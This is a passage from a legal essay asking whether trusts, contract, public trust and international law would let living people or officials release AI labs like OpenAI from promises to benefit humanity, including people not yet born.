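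In 1928 a judge said such beneficiaries are treated "just as though they formed one person". So separate claim-holders can act as a single body without a committee or a constitution, as long as nobody dissents. If humanity consisted only of living adults, it could in theory release a lab this way.

All the beneficiaries of a trust have to agree to change or end it, including people who may never receive anything. In the High Court of Justice's *Susan Mary Harvey & Anor v Pamela Van Hoorn* (2023), a widow and her son wanted to change a family trust to avoid a tax bill. The trustees could choose to give the money to other descendants of the son's grandparents, including any born before 2069. Those relatives weren't entitled to any of the money, but the judge accepted that people in their position can stop a trust from being ended. The adults consented in writing, and the family had to ask the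 court to consent on behalf of the children and the unborn.

A class of beneficiaries stays open as long as it could gain another member. The High Court of Justice's *Sally West & Anor v Elizabeth Ann Bullivant* (2026) concerned a trust for the children of a 78-year-old woman. Her four daughters were all adults and had already received most of the money, but the court still had to consider whether she might have a fifth child, since women in their seventies have reportedly given birth using donated eggs. The judge let the trustees treat the class as closed because she had had a hysterectomy in 1984 and was virtually certain not to adopt. Humankind is virtually certain to have more children, and as long as that is true, living people can't use the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* to release a lab from a promise that covers those children.

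Guernsey's courts have been more willing to disregard people who might later become beneficiaries. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Saunders v Vautier, Rusnano and the recent amendment to Article 43*, Guernsey's Court of Appeal held that a sole beneficiary could end a trust even though someone had a power to add more beneficiaries. The local statute required only that all the beneficiaries exist and that none is a minor. A promise to "whomever we may later decide to include" would resemble that trust, but a promise to "all of humanity" is more like the English trusts, whose wording already covers people not yet born.

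### When a court consents for the unborn

In the 1950s the Chapman family asked English judges to rearrange a trust on behalf of infants and unborn beneficiaries, arguing that the courts had an inherent power to do this. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, disagreed in *Chapman and Others v. Chapman and Others* (1954). It confined the power to emergencies and genuine disputes, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*. Parliament then passed an Act giving the courts the missing power to supply consent, as the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings (2017) describe it. So even judges, who had no stake in the money, needed authorisation to consent for the unborn.

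Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court may approve, on behalf of children, people who lack mental capacity and "any person unborn", an arrangement that varies or revokes a trust, but only if it would be for that person's benefit. The exception is for certain "protective" trusts, which typically pay an income to one person and pass it to a discretionary class, such as his family, if he goes bankrupt. Members of that class may lose their interest without gaining anything, as long as the main beneficiary's own interest hasn't yet failed and the court thinks the arrangement fit to approve.

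The High Court of Justice's *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020) illustrates how seriously judges take the benefit test. James Cayzer-Colvin was 55 and had two adult daughters. The family wanted its trusts to last for 125 years from the date of the court's order instead of ending in about 2050, which meant removing the daughters' right to receive their shares outright if they were alive on the old end date. Nobody expected a third child, but one born before the elder daughter's 25th birthday, less than five months after the judgment, would have had the same right. The judge said he had to assume that the child would be born, "however unlikely that may be", and then ask whether it would be better off. He decided that it would, since it would share in the advantages of the longer trusts, and the two daughters had agreed to give up the same right.

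A gain on paper may not be enough. In *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts* (1964), the judge said the court also considers the whole bargain, including how much each side gains and how strong its bargaining position is. Dana has no bargaining position. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), Lord Denning said the court's job was to "protect those who cannot protect themselves", and the court refused to approve the scheme.

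The wishes of the person who made the gift matter less. The Oxford casebook describes a variation that a court approved for unborn children even though it went against what the settlor had wanted for the adults. Evidence of what OpenAI's founders intended in 2015 would therefore carry little weight by itself. The court would mainly consider how the change affected Dana.

### £100 for everyone alive

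Suppose a lab puts £820 billion in an English trust for all of humanity, living and future, and the trust pays out only its income. At a 3% annual return after inflation, the income is £24.6 billion a year, or £3 for each of 8.2 billion people. The lab now wants to end the trust and give each living person £100.

This is a good deal for everyone alive. A woman with 40 years to live could buy £3 a year for the rest of her life for about £69, so she is £31 better off. A newborn with 80 years to live would need about £91. The living gain what people like Dana lose, because £100 is the price of £3 a year for ever and nobody alive now will live for ever.

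The lab first needs the agreement of every living adult, because the Act lets the court consent only for people who can't consent themselves or can't yet be identified. If Clara refuses, the judge can't overrule her. If she and the more than five billion other adults all sign, the judge might still approve on behalf of the newborn, who would be £9 better off, although *Van Gruisen* suggests the judge might hesitate even then.

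The judge has to refuse on Dana's behalf because she would lose £3 a year and receive nothing. The Act does not let the judge approve that, however much the living would gain. The lab's lawyers might argue that she will probably inherit some of the money, but nothing obliges her ancestors to save it. They might also argue that she may never be born, but the judge has to assume that she will be.

They could also use Parfit's non-identity problem to argue that paying everyone £100 will change who has children with whom, so Dana owes her existence to the payout. The method in *Swan* leaves little room for this argument. The judge took the child's birth as given and compared how that same child would do under the old terms and the new ones. He wasn't addressing Parfit's problem, and a philosopher could object that his method, applied to Dana, compares her life with one she could never have had.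 But the method is workable for a court that has to protect somebody.

The lab would do better if it offered every future person £4 a year instead of £3, in return for more freedom over how it invests. A judge could approve that, but the lab would then owe Dana more than before. The benefit test allows a court to replace what she is owed with something better, but to end the duty outright only if she would be better off without it. That can happen. In *Harvey*, the family wanted to remove the son's right to the money because it would have cost him tax. But it is hard to see how being owed £3 a year would harm Dana.

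The labs' actual missions would be much harder for a judge to assess. The Act covers property held on trust, while OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations whose missions aren't sums of money. No judge can work out what a duty to ensure that AGI benefits everyone is worth to someone born in 2160. If the same test applied, that uncertainty would help Dana, because the lab would have to persuade the court that she would gain.

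### The American rules

Many US states have adopted versions of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that allows virtual representation, in which one person stands in for another. In Maine's version, *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*, a living person can bind an unborn one if their interests on the question are substantially identical and don't conflict. A parent can also bind an unborn child if there is no conflict of interest, according to the Colorado Bar Association. Arizona also bars a parent who set up the trust from representing the child in ending or changing it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Virtual Representation Statutes Chart* (2021).

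These rules would let Clara's baby represent Dana on some questions. If the lab wanted to move its fund to a safer bank, both would have the same interest. But the baby can't represent her on whether to share out the fund now, since it would get £100 and she would get nothing. Everyone alive has the same conflict of interest with her, so nobody can represent her on the most important question.

When virtual representation isn't available, the court may have to appoint a guardian ad litem to look after the unborn person's interests in the case. Without one, according to JD Supra, the court's decision may not bind the unborn. The code also lets a court appoint a "representative", whose role is looser and who may consider the general benefit to living members of the person's family. That is quite sensible for a grandchild due in ten years, because a better-off family will probably bring the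 child up better. But Dana's living family in 2030 would be roughly her great-great-grandparents, and giving them £100 would do very little for her.

### Who speaks for future people in public law

Trust law protects the members of a family or another defined class. Several countries and international bodies have tried to protect future generations in general, but none of the following arrangements gives anyone the power to waive what future people are owed.

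The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, an office that the Welsh legislature created in 2015, comes closest to being Dana's official guardian. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. But if a commissioner told a council that it could ignore future people, the council would still be bound, because its duty comes from the legislation.

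Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that parts of the country's climate law were unconstitutional because the law didn't do enough to plan emission cuts after 2030. The people who sued were alive, and they won because postponing so many of the cuts threatened their own future freedom. The court said that the state must also protect future generations, but that people not yet born don't yet have fundamental rights. On that view, no one holds a right that corresponds to the state's duty, so no one can waive that duty. Parliament could amend the constitution, but that would change the law rather than give up a right on behalf of the unborn.

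International statements are weaker. In the Declaration on Future Generations, which the United Nations adopted in September 2024, governments promised to take the interests of future people into account, but the declaration isn't legally binding. The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change treated those interests as something states should consider when they carry out their existing obligations. Neither document authorizes anyone to bargain on behalf of future people.

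The Philippine Supreme Court came closest to letting living people act for the unborn. In *Minors Oposa* (1993), it allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves, their generation and future generations. The children were trying to protect the forests, so the court didn't have to decide whether they could also have given the forests up. But people who bring a lawsuit can usually settle it or lose it. Under Philippine rules, a class suit can't be settled without the court's approval, so a judge would at least have had to look at the terms. If the children had settled for cash, future generations would have been protected only if that judge applied something like the English benefit test.

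## Contract law: third-party beneficiaries and when their rights become fixed

Suppose Ben pays Ann $40 to drive his mother to hospital. American law may give his mother her own right under their contract, even though she never spoke to Ann. After a certain point, Ben may also be unable to cancel the lift without her agreement. If humanity is in the mother's position, there might be a point under contract law after which the people who made a promise for its benefit can no longer end it.

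Lawyers call someone in the mother's position a third-party beneficiary. She needs a contract to benefit from. OpenAI's published Charter isn't a contract, because nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for it. But OpenAI has made agreements with people who wanted something from it, such as early donors and two attorneys general.

### Which outsiders have rights

Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to repay it to Lawrence, because Holly owed Lawrence the same amount. When Fox didn't pay, New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him in *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), although Lawrence had no part in the deal. In a later New York case, a dying woman left her husband the use of her house for life in return for his promise to leave money to her niece in his will. He never changed the will, and the court let the niece sue his estate.

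Courts used to call Lawrence a creditor beneficiary and the niece a donee beneficiary, but the Restatement (Second) of Contracts dropped both terms. Under section 302, an outsider is an "intended" beneficiary if giving them a right would help carry out what the parties intended, and if either keeping the promise would pay off a debt the promisee owes them or the circumstances show that the promisee meant them to have the benefit. Anyone else who gains is an "incidental" beneficiary and has no rights under the contract. Ben's mother is probably an intended beneficiary, while the garage where Ann fills up on the way is an incidental one.

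California has its own test, which the California Supreme Court's *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* set out in 2019. The plaintiff, who worked for a travel company, said she had been underpaid and sued ADP, which ran her employer's payroll. Under the test, an outsider can sue only if:

1. she would in fact benefit from the contract;
2. a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, which takes more than knowing that she would gain;
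3. letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and what the parties could reasonably expect.

The employee failed the second part because the employer had hired ADP for the employer's own benefit. She also failed the third, because employee lawsuits would have raised ADP's costs, which ADP would have passed on to the employer.

Humanity would do better than she did on the second part. Latsonas recounts that in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman suggested that a nonprofit should hold powerful AI so that it would belong to the people. Musk later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit commitment. Whether the founders ever made a binding contract is disputed, but if they did, benefiting humanity was plainly one of its motivating purposes.

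The third part is harder. The court asks whether third-party lawsuits would fit what the founders were trying to do, not whether the founders thought about lawsuits. Two people starting a research lab would hardly expect that any of seven billion strangers could sue them over how they ran it. The law firm Severson notes that when Oakland sued over the National Football League's policy on moving teams, the city met the first two parts by showing that it benefited from the policy and that one purpose of the policy was to benefit host cities, but it still had to meet the third.

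The best argument for letting humanity sue comes from *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), in which a lawyer allegedly botched a will. The intended heirs could sue him because the client was dead and nobody else could hold him responsible. OpenAI's founders and donors can bring their own lawsuits while they are alive, but once they have all died, a court might have more reason to let someone else sue.

### Promises made to a government

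American courts are stricter when the promisee is a government, because nearly everything a government buys is meant to benefit the public. In 1928 a warehouse owner whose building had burned down sued a water company that had promised the city to keep up the pressure in its fire hydrants. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against him, reasoning that if he could sue, so could a visitor who caught a cold in a public building because a contractor had failed to heat it.

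Section 313 of the Restatement adopts much the same approach. Someone who promises a government to serve the public doesn't have to compensate members of the public for the resulting losses unless the contract says so, or unless the government would itself be liable to them and a direct lawsuit fits the contract and the law behind it. The section's wording concerns compensation, so it doesn't prevent a court from ordering a company to keep its promise. But courts often apply the section to every claim under a government contract, according to *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a law review article that criticises the practice. The article argues that private contracts can cause runaway liability too. For example, every shop further down the chain might want to sue a parts supplier that delivers late.

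The California Supreme Court's *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974) shows how much people whom a contract was meant to help can lose under the stricter approach. The federal government paid companies to train and employ jobless residents of East Los Angeles. Socoma was to receive $950,000 for hiring 650 people. According to the complaint, it provided only 186 jobs and wrongfully ended 139 of them. Residents who qualified for the jobs sued for $5,550 per missing job, mostly in lost wages. The contract required Socoma to refund the government about $1,460 per missing job.

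The residents lost by four votes to three. The majority thought the government had used the jobs as a means of improving the neighbourhood, so the residents were only incidental beneficiaries. It also saw the refund clause, and a procedure for a government officer to decide disputes, as signs that the parties hadn't meant to let residents sue. The dissenters thought the government wanted to help both the neighbourhood and its unemployed residents.

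This resembles the disagreement over whether a promise to humanity is made to humankind as one body or to each person. On the majority's approach, a court might say that OpenAI's mission serves humankind and that Clara's gains are only a means to that. The dissent wouldn't help her much either, because it relied on the residents being a limited class of no more than 2,017 people whom the government had certified as disadvantaged. It agreed that ordinary members of the public can't sue under a contract for the general good, and humanity is the broadest possible class of people.

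In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had signed agreements with the federal government capping what they charged clinics and hospitals that mostly serve the poor. A county that ran some of these facilities sued, claiming that the companies had overcharged them. The county lost, even though the agreements named such facilities as the recipients of the discounts, because the agreements only repeated duties from a statute that gave the facilities no right to sue. The Court also worried that thousands of facilities would bring uncoordinated lawsuits with conflicting results.

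### OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in OpenAI's memoranda with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI negotiated these terms, whereas the drug makers in *Astra* signed a standard form, so a court couldn't simply say that the memoranda repeat a statute. But a judge might object that suing under a memorandum gets around the rule that a charity's beneficiaries can't sue.

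The memoranda also leave supervision to the attorneys general, who meet OpenAI's executives regularly and can hire experts at the company's expense. This arrangement resembles the dispute procedure that counted against the residents in *Martinez*. So humanity is probably not an intended beneficiary of the memoranda in the legal sense, even though they restate a mission to benefit it.

Some third parties have won rights under agreements with public bodies. The law review article mentions prisoners in Arizona who could enforce a court-approved settlement with the state's prison department, and tenants who could enforce their landlord's contract with the federal housing department. Both groups were small enough to identify, and letting them sue didn't expose anyone to billions of lawsuits.

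The attorneys general could have written into the memoranda a right for the public to enforce them, though *Astra* left open whether a government agency may authorise outsiders to enforce its contracts. A narrow clause might, for example, let anyone ask a court to order OpenAI to publish its Charter without letting them claim money. That would remove most of the worry about ruinous liability, but not about conflicting judgments.

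### When the makers can no longer cancel

If someone is an intended beneficiary, section 311 of the Restatement sets out when the others lose the power to cancel. For Ben's mother, it works like this:

1. If the contract says that Ben and Ann can't cancel or change the lift without her agreement, they can't.
2. If it doesn't say so, they can cancel or change the lift by agreeing to do so. They don't have to ask her.
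3. They lose this power if, before she hears of the change, she does one of three things: she materially changes her position in justifiable reliance on the promise, for example by paying a deposit on a hotel near the hospital; she sues Ann over the promise; or she assents to it because Ann or Ben asked her to.
4. After that, a deal between Ben and Ann can't take away her right. If Ann has paid Ben $25 to call off the lift, his mother can claim the $25.

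So Ben and Ann can take away the mother's right at first, but it may later become one that only she can give up. A will theorist could say that the claim becomes fully hers at that point.

States disagree about when a beneficiary's right becomes fixed. Williston compares releasing the promisor to taking back a gift. He thinks nobody should extinguish a right the beneficiary already has without her consent, so the only question is when the right arises. In Pennsylvania, the traditional rule for gifts is that the right arises at once, and the state's highest court kept that rule in *Biggins v. Shore* (1989) instead of adopting section 311. Illinois's highest court dropped immediate vesting in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) because it restricted people's freedom to change their contracts, according to Casebriefs, a collection of case summaries.

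California's Civil Code lets an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it", but it doesn't specify when the parties lose the power to rescind. In *Goonewardene*, the court said judges could develop the 1872 provision, so its wording doesn't rule out a cut-off like the one in section 311.

These differences could matter a lot for a founders' agreement. Suppose Musk and OpenAI had a contract with humanity as its intended beneficiary. Under the Pennsylvania rule, they would have lost the power to cancel it as soon as they made it. Under section 311, they could still cancel it as part of a settlement, unless a beneficiary had already relied on it, sued on it, or assented to it at either party's request.

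The parties can also reserve the right to change the arrangement. Open Textbooks gives the example of life insurance, where the customer usually keeps the right to name a different beneficiary. A widow who spent money in expectation of the payout has no claim if the policy let her husband replace her as beneficiary and he did so. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the clause on ending California's memorandum by mutual consent reserves a similar right.

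### The English rules

With some exceptions, English law did not let outsiders enforce a contract until Parliament passed the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit them and nothing in the contract shows that the parties meant otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. They needn't exist when the parties make the contract, so Dana could qualify as a member of "all of humanity".

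The Act has its own rules on when the parties lose the power to cancel:

| | Restatement, section 311 | English Act of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Assent | Counts only if one of the parties asked for it | Counts once the outsider has communicated it to the promisor |
| Reliance | The outsider must materially change position, and with good reason | The promisor must know of the reliance, or the outsider must have relied in a way the promisor could reasonably have foreseen |
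| Lawsuit | Fixes the right | Not on the list |
| Can the contract reserve a power to cancel? | Yes | Yes, by an express term |
| Can a court do without the outsider's consent? | The section gives no such power | Yes, if nobody can find the outsider, if they lack mental capacity, or if nobody can tell whether they relied |

The rule in the last row gives a judge something close to a power to release a promise on someone else's behalf. If Clara had relied on a lab's promise and nobody could find her village, an English court could let the parties cancel the contract without her consent and could order them to pay her compensation. Under the 1958 Act on trusts, by contrast, a judge can't overrule an absent adult merely because she is hard to find.

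The Act doesn't cover a company's constitution, which binds the company and its members. If an English lab put its mission only in its articles of association, outsiders would gain no rights from it under the Act.

### Whether a petition could fix the right

Suppose a million people sign a petition that reads "We accept OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity." In England, if the promise was in a suitable contract, the petition could fix the signatories' rights as soon as it reached OpenAI. Under section 311 of the Restatement, it would not fix their rights unless OpenAI or the other party to the contract had invited people to accept. This rule prevents strangers from limiting the parties' power to change their contract by sending an uninvited acceptance.

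The open letter that Not For Private Gain organised in 2025 fails for other reasons too. Its signatories wrote to the attorneys general, not to OpenAI, months before OpenAI agreed to the memoranda, so they couldn't have been accepting those promises. An invitation to accept would be easy to arrange, though. If Rob Bonta's office put up a web page asking people to register their acceptance of the memorandum, each person who registered would have a good argument that he and OpenAI could no longer cancel it without their consent, provided that they were intended beneficiaries.

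One person with a fixed right might be enough to protect everyone. OpenAI can't make AGI safe for Clara alone, so if her right became fixed and OpenAI had to honour it, the others would benefit even if their own rights could still be cancelled. But OpenAI could pay her for a release. With a million signatories, it would have to pay every one of them for a release, and a single refusal could keep the duty in place.

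Reliance is harder to show. Someone who took a lower salary to work at OpenAI because of its mission has clearly changed position. Most people have at most read about the mission without acting on it, which isn't reliance.

Dana can't rely, sue or assent before 2160, so she does badly under both systems. If OpenAI and the attorneys general cancelled in 2040, she would have no right to stop them. Only a term forbidding cancellation, as in the first step of section 311, would protect her, because it would bind the parties from the day they signed without anyone having to act.

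Somebody would still have to enforce such a term. If a future attorney general agreed to let OpenAI drop its mission despite the term, the release would be ineffective, but the official who would normally sue over it would be the one who had granted it. A judge might then take more seriously the argument from *Lucas v. Hamm* that a member of the public should be able to sue because nobody else will. That person would have to ask for a court order rather than damages, because nobody could calculate what one person had lost when a company stopped trying to benefit 8.2 billion people.

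## Property held in trust for the public

In the nineteenth century, American courts had to decide whether a public body can give away property it is supposed to protect, after the Illinois legislature gave a railway company nearly all the land under Chicago's harbour.

Under the public trust doctrine in American law, each state owns the beds of its navigable lakes and rivers but holds them in trust for its people, so that they can travel, trade and fish there. A state can sell a disused office building to the highest bidder, but it can't sell a whole harbour that way, because the buyer would then control something the state is supposed to look after for everybody.

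### The harbour at Chicago

In April 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan for a mile out from its tracks, more than a thousand acres. The bill had started as a plan to let Chicago enlarge its harbour, but legislators changed it before it passed. Under the final version, the railroad could never sell the land or obstruct the harbour, and it had to pay the state a share of its earnings there.

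Four years later a new legislature repealed the grant. The railway argued that Illinois couldn't take back property it had already handed over. According to Kearney and Merrill's *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine* (2004), this was a strong argument at the time because the Supreme Court had held that the US Constitution protects completed grants of property from repeal.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the railway by four votes to three in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). Justice Stephen Field wrote for the majority that a state can no more "abdicate its trust" over navigable waters than it can give up its power to keep the peace. He made exceptions for parcels of the lake bed granted for wharves, docks and piers that help people use the water, and for parcels whose loss does no substantial harm to the public's interest in the rest. The grant barred the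 railway from selling the land, but that didn't make the grant valid, because the company could still lease the land for as long as it liked and then renew the lease.

The three dissenters didn't see how a state's power to grant land under water could depend on the size of the parcel. A thousand acres was very little compared with Lake Michigan, and they thought Illinois could buy the land back by compulsory purchase if it regretted the deal. But then the public would have to pay to recover something it had never agreed to give up. Field's test was also less about acreage than about the harbour, most of which the grant covered.

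In Hohfeld's terms, Illinois lacked the power to end its duty, and its people had a matching immunity. Field treated the legislature as a trustee trying to escape its own duty, so its 1869 act didn't count as a release by the people, even though they had elected the legislature. If he was right, looking after a claim on the public's behalf doesn't give anyone, even an elected body, the power to waive it.

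Field was less clear about what happens when a trustee makes such a grant. He wrote that it would be, "if not absolutely void on its face", open to revocation. If the grant was void, the people of Illinois never lost their harbour. If it was only revocable, they got the harbour back because the 1873 legislature chose to revoke the grant, and a legislature friendlier to the railway could have let it stand. If a release in 2030 is void, the lab still owes Dana its duty even if nobody objects, but if the release is only revocable, she has to hope that someone revokes it.

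Field also relied on the principle that no legislature can bind its successors on matters of government. His example was Canfield, Ohio. An 1846 law said that the town would permanently be the county seat if its citizens met certain conditions. They did, but in 1874 the legislature moved the county seat anyway, and the Court allowed it. The same principle makes it hard to protect a lab's mission by statute, because if Congress passed a law making the mission permanent, a later Congress could repeal it. In Field's view, the trust over the harbour avoids this problem because it came with the state's sovereignty and was not enacted by any legislature.

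Kearney and Merrill call the rule against giving away the lake bed an innovation. Earlier law had mostly let a state sell the land while the public kept its right to use the water above it. Field admitted he couldn't cite a case striking down a grant like this one, though he thought that was because no state had ever made one. Kearney and Merrill also list questions his opinion left open, including whether a legislature can change the rule and whether a state can transfer trust property to a nonprofit.

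### Mono Lake

Illinois courts later greatly weakened the doctrine. They accepted that the legislature was the trustee but deferred to its decisions. As a result, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lakefront and the Public Trust Doctrine*, the doctrine became little more than a requirement that the legislature authorise what was done with the property.

The law professor Joseph Sax revived the public trust doctrine in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970), after Americans had begun suing the government agencies that were supposed to protect their air, forests and parks. Blumm and Schwartz (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax*, credit him with the idea that courts could use the doctrine to protect natural resources in general, including for future generations. His article influenced Tim Such, a Berkeley student who, according to Mono Basin Research's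 *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, was the first to suggest using the doctrine in court to save the lake.

Mono Lake lies just east of Yosemite National Park. In 1940 California let Los Angeles take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed it. The officials who granted the permit called the harm to the lake unfortunate, but they believed the law gave them no choice, since it ranked household use of water above every other use. By 1979 the lake had dropped 43 feet and shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. One of its two main islands had become a peninsula, so coyotes could reach the nests of California gulls.

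Environmental groups sued, and the Supreme Court of California's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) set out what the state's duty as trustee involves:

1. The state must consider the effect on the lake before it lets anyone take water, and must protect the lake whenever that is feasible.
2. It may still approve uses that harm the lake, because California's cities couldn't exist without water from distant streams.
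3. After approving a use, it must go on supervising it and may change its mind. Past decisions don't bind it if they were mistaken or no longer suit current needs.
4. Nobody can acquire a permanent right to harm the lake, however long they have relied on a permit.

The court said that some responsible body should properly examine how much water Los Angeles could have, since nobody ever had. It didn't decide the amount itself. In 1994 the state's water board cut the amount the city could take so that the lake could rise again.

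California's attorney general argued that any public purpose should count as a use of the trust. The court rejected this because it would have let the state do whatever it wanted with the lake. Draining the lake would not have carried out the trust, even if having plenty of water led Los Angeles's customers to pay more tax.

The duty to keep supervising would help Dana if living people had released a lab. Under the Mono Lake rule, officials in her lifetime could reopen a decision officials made in 2030. But she wouldn't be entitled to any particular result. The state has to consider the gulls, but it may still put the city first if the city's need is great enough.

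### Where the doctrine stops

Most public trust cases concern water and shores. Blumm and Schwartz describe some extensions, such as to privately owned beaches in New Jersey and groundwater in Hawaii. They also quote the legal scholar James Huffman, who says courts have largely rejected Sax's invitation to free the doctrine from its historical limits. The doctrine has grown, as Blumm and Schwartz say, but very unevenly, and most of their American examples come from a handful of states.

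Attempts to apply the public trust doctrine to the atmosphere have mostly failed in federal courts. In *Alec L. v. McCarthy*, young people argued that the federal government held the atmosphere in trust and therefore had to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the doctrine belongs to state law and doesn't bind the federal government. Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, calls the opinion "unreflective" and argues that it relied on passing remarks by the Supreme Court.

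The young people who brought *Juliana v. United States* did better at first. In 2016 a federal judge in Oregon let their case go ahead, reasoning that the Constitution's due process clause implies a public trust. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025. In almost ten years of litigation, no court decided whether the government had broken its duty.

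Sixteen young people in Montana won *Held v. Montana*, a challenge to a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. The state's highest court upheld their victory in 2024. They won because Montana's constitution gives people a right to "a clean and healthful environment", so they didn't need to show that the state held the climate in trust. Anyone who wants a duty that an ordinary legislature can't end would probably do better to put it in a constitution than to ask judges to find it in the public trust doctrine.

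### Whether a lab could be a trustee

In the public trust cases the trustee is a state, which has the duty because it is the sovereign owner of the lake bed, whether or not it ever promised anything. An AI lab did make a promise about its mission, but it is more like the railway, which wanted to make money from something that mattered to the whole public. Illinois could take back the harbour because the harbour had belonged to it in the first place. No state has ever owned AGI, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models largely with investors' money.

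Some of the data that goes into the models might be a better candidate for trust property. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposed in 2021 that American states and cities should hold their residents' personal data in public trust. Officials could let companies use the data if that benefited the public broadly and not just a few firms. This would need legislation, so it would avoid complaints like Huffman's that judges are inventing public rights. A more obvious objection is that the government would control information that many people would least like it to have. Data is also hard to take back. Illinois got its harbour back intact, but cancelling a company's licence would not remove what its model had already learned from people's records.

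OpenAI's nonprofit holds its property, including its control of the for-profit company, for a purpose. Charity law, not the public trust doctrine, governs that property, but Field's rule would still be a sensible way to judge what the nonprofit does with it. Selling a few of its shares to pay for safety research would be like granting a parcel for a wharf. Giving up control of the company would be like giving away the harbour, because control lets the nonprofit hold the company to the mission. Field would probably have objected to OpenAI's original restructuring plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control, and been more tolerant of the version OpenAI completed.

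His point about leases also applies here. Suppose the nonprofit kept its right to appoint the company's directors but let the company sign a 50-year exclusive licence for all its models. The nonprofit would then have formal control over very little. Small sales can have the same effect. If a lab sold a twentieth of its original computing equipment every year, no single sale would look like abandoning the mission, but after 20 years none of the equipment would be left. A court using Field's test would have to count the earlier sales along with the latest one.

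A rule that only prevents anyone from releasing the lab doesn't cover these cases. If Ann has promised Ben that she will give his mother a lift on Tuesday, and she sells her car on Monday, she still owes Ben the lift but has made it much harder to provide. A lab that sold all its models to a company with no mission would still have its duty but no way to perform it. Field's rule protects the means of keeping the promise as well as the duty, while leaving the trustee free to make deals that help. For a promise that has to last for centuries, I think that is better than forbidding every transfer or guarding only against formal releases.

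However, the rule works well for harbours partly because it is fairly easy to tell whether ships can still use one. "Benefits all of humanity" is so broad that a lab could describe almost any profitable deal as serving the mission. A lake has particular uses, so the California court could reject the argument that any public purpose is enough. A court would find it much harder to reject that argument for OpenAI's mission, unless it relied on the more specific commitments in the Charter.

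Supervision is also a problem. California reviews how Los Angeles uses water, but a lab that reconsidered its own past decisions would be reviewing itself and could easily reinterpret its promise. The rule needs an outsider who can reopen the lab's decisions before the lab publishes a model that anyone can copy, because the release can't be undone afterward.

Investors would probably dislike the rule, but it needn't take away everything they paid for. Field thought Illinois might owe the railway for improvements the company had made to the harbour. The California court said that people who acquire trust property can keep what they build on it but can't insist on using it in ways that harm the trust. A lab's investors would similarly have a right to their share of the profits, but not to profits that the lab could earn only by dropping its mission.

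Even with a good supervisor, the doctrine would protect the people of one state rather than all of humanity. The California court began its history of the public trust with the Roman idea that air, running water and the sea are "common to mankind", but the trust it enforced was for the people of California. Field said that everyone would regard transferring Chicago's harbour to a foreign country as a gross perversion of the trust. If California held AI in trust on the same terms, its officials might have a duty to keep the benefits at home, and Clara, who lives elsewhere, would have no claim.

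## International law: duties owed to all states and rights vested in mankind

Clara might hope for more from international law, under which every state owes some duties to all the others. One treaty even gives mankind property on the deep ocean floor.

### Duties that a state owes to all the others

Most duties between states are like Ann's promise to Ben. If France promises Spain to keep a mountain road open and then closes it, Spain can complain and Peru can't.

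In *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), the International Court of Justice described a wider kind of duty, one owed to all states. The case was about a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain until a Spanish court declared it bankrupt. Belgium sued Spain because most of the shareholders were Belgian. It lost because the Court held that the right to bring a claim for a wrong to the company belonged to Canada.

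The Court distinguished what a state owes to another state from what it owes to the international community as a whole. It called the second kind obligations *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all", and said that all states have a legal interest in protecting the rights involved because of their importance. Its examples included the bans on aggression and genocide and the protection from slavery. Belgium wasn't relying on any such obligation, so the passage didn't affect the result, but lawyers have treated it as the standard statement of the idea ever since.

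If Spain practised slavery, then, Peru could complain even if no Peruvian had suffered. This is close to the distributive reading of a promise to humanity, except that the claims belong to about 200 states instead of 8.2 billion people. Clara has no claim herself and has to hope that her government will use its own.

A state can also bind itself to the whole world by making an announcement. In 1974 the Court held that France had a duty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had said publicly that it would. France had received nothing in return, and the Court didn't require any other state to accept the promise. It also refused to read the statements as leaving France free to change its mind at will. This is probably the closest thing in law to a binding promise to everyone, and it avoids the difficulties about uptake. But the rule applies to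 states, so OpenAI's Charter has no such effect in international law.

### Norms that states can't contract out of

States can derogate from most rules of international law by agreeing to follow different ones between themselves, but they cannot derogate from peremptory norms. Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a norm as peremptory if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no derogation from it is permitted. Under the same article, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. A treaty between two states to trade in slaves, for example, would be void even though both had agreed to it.

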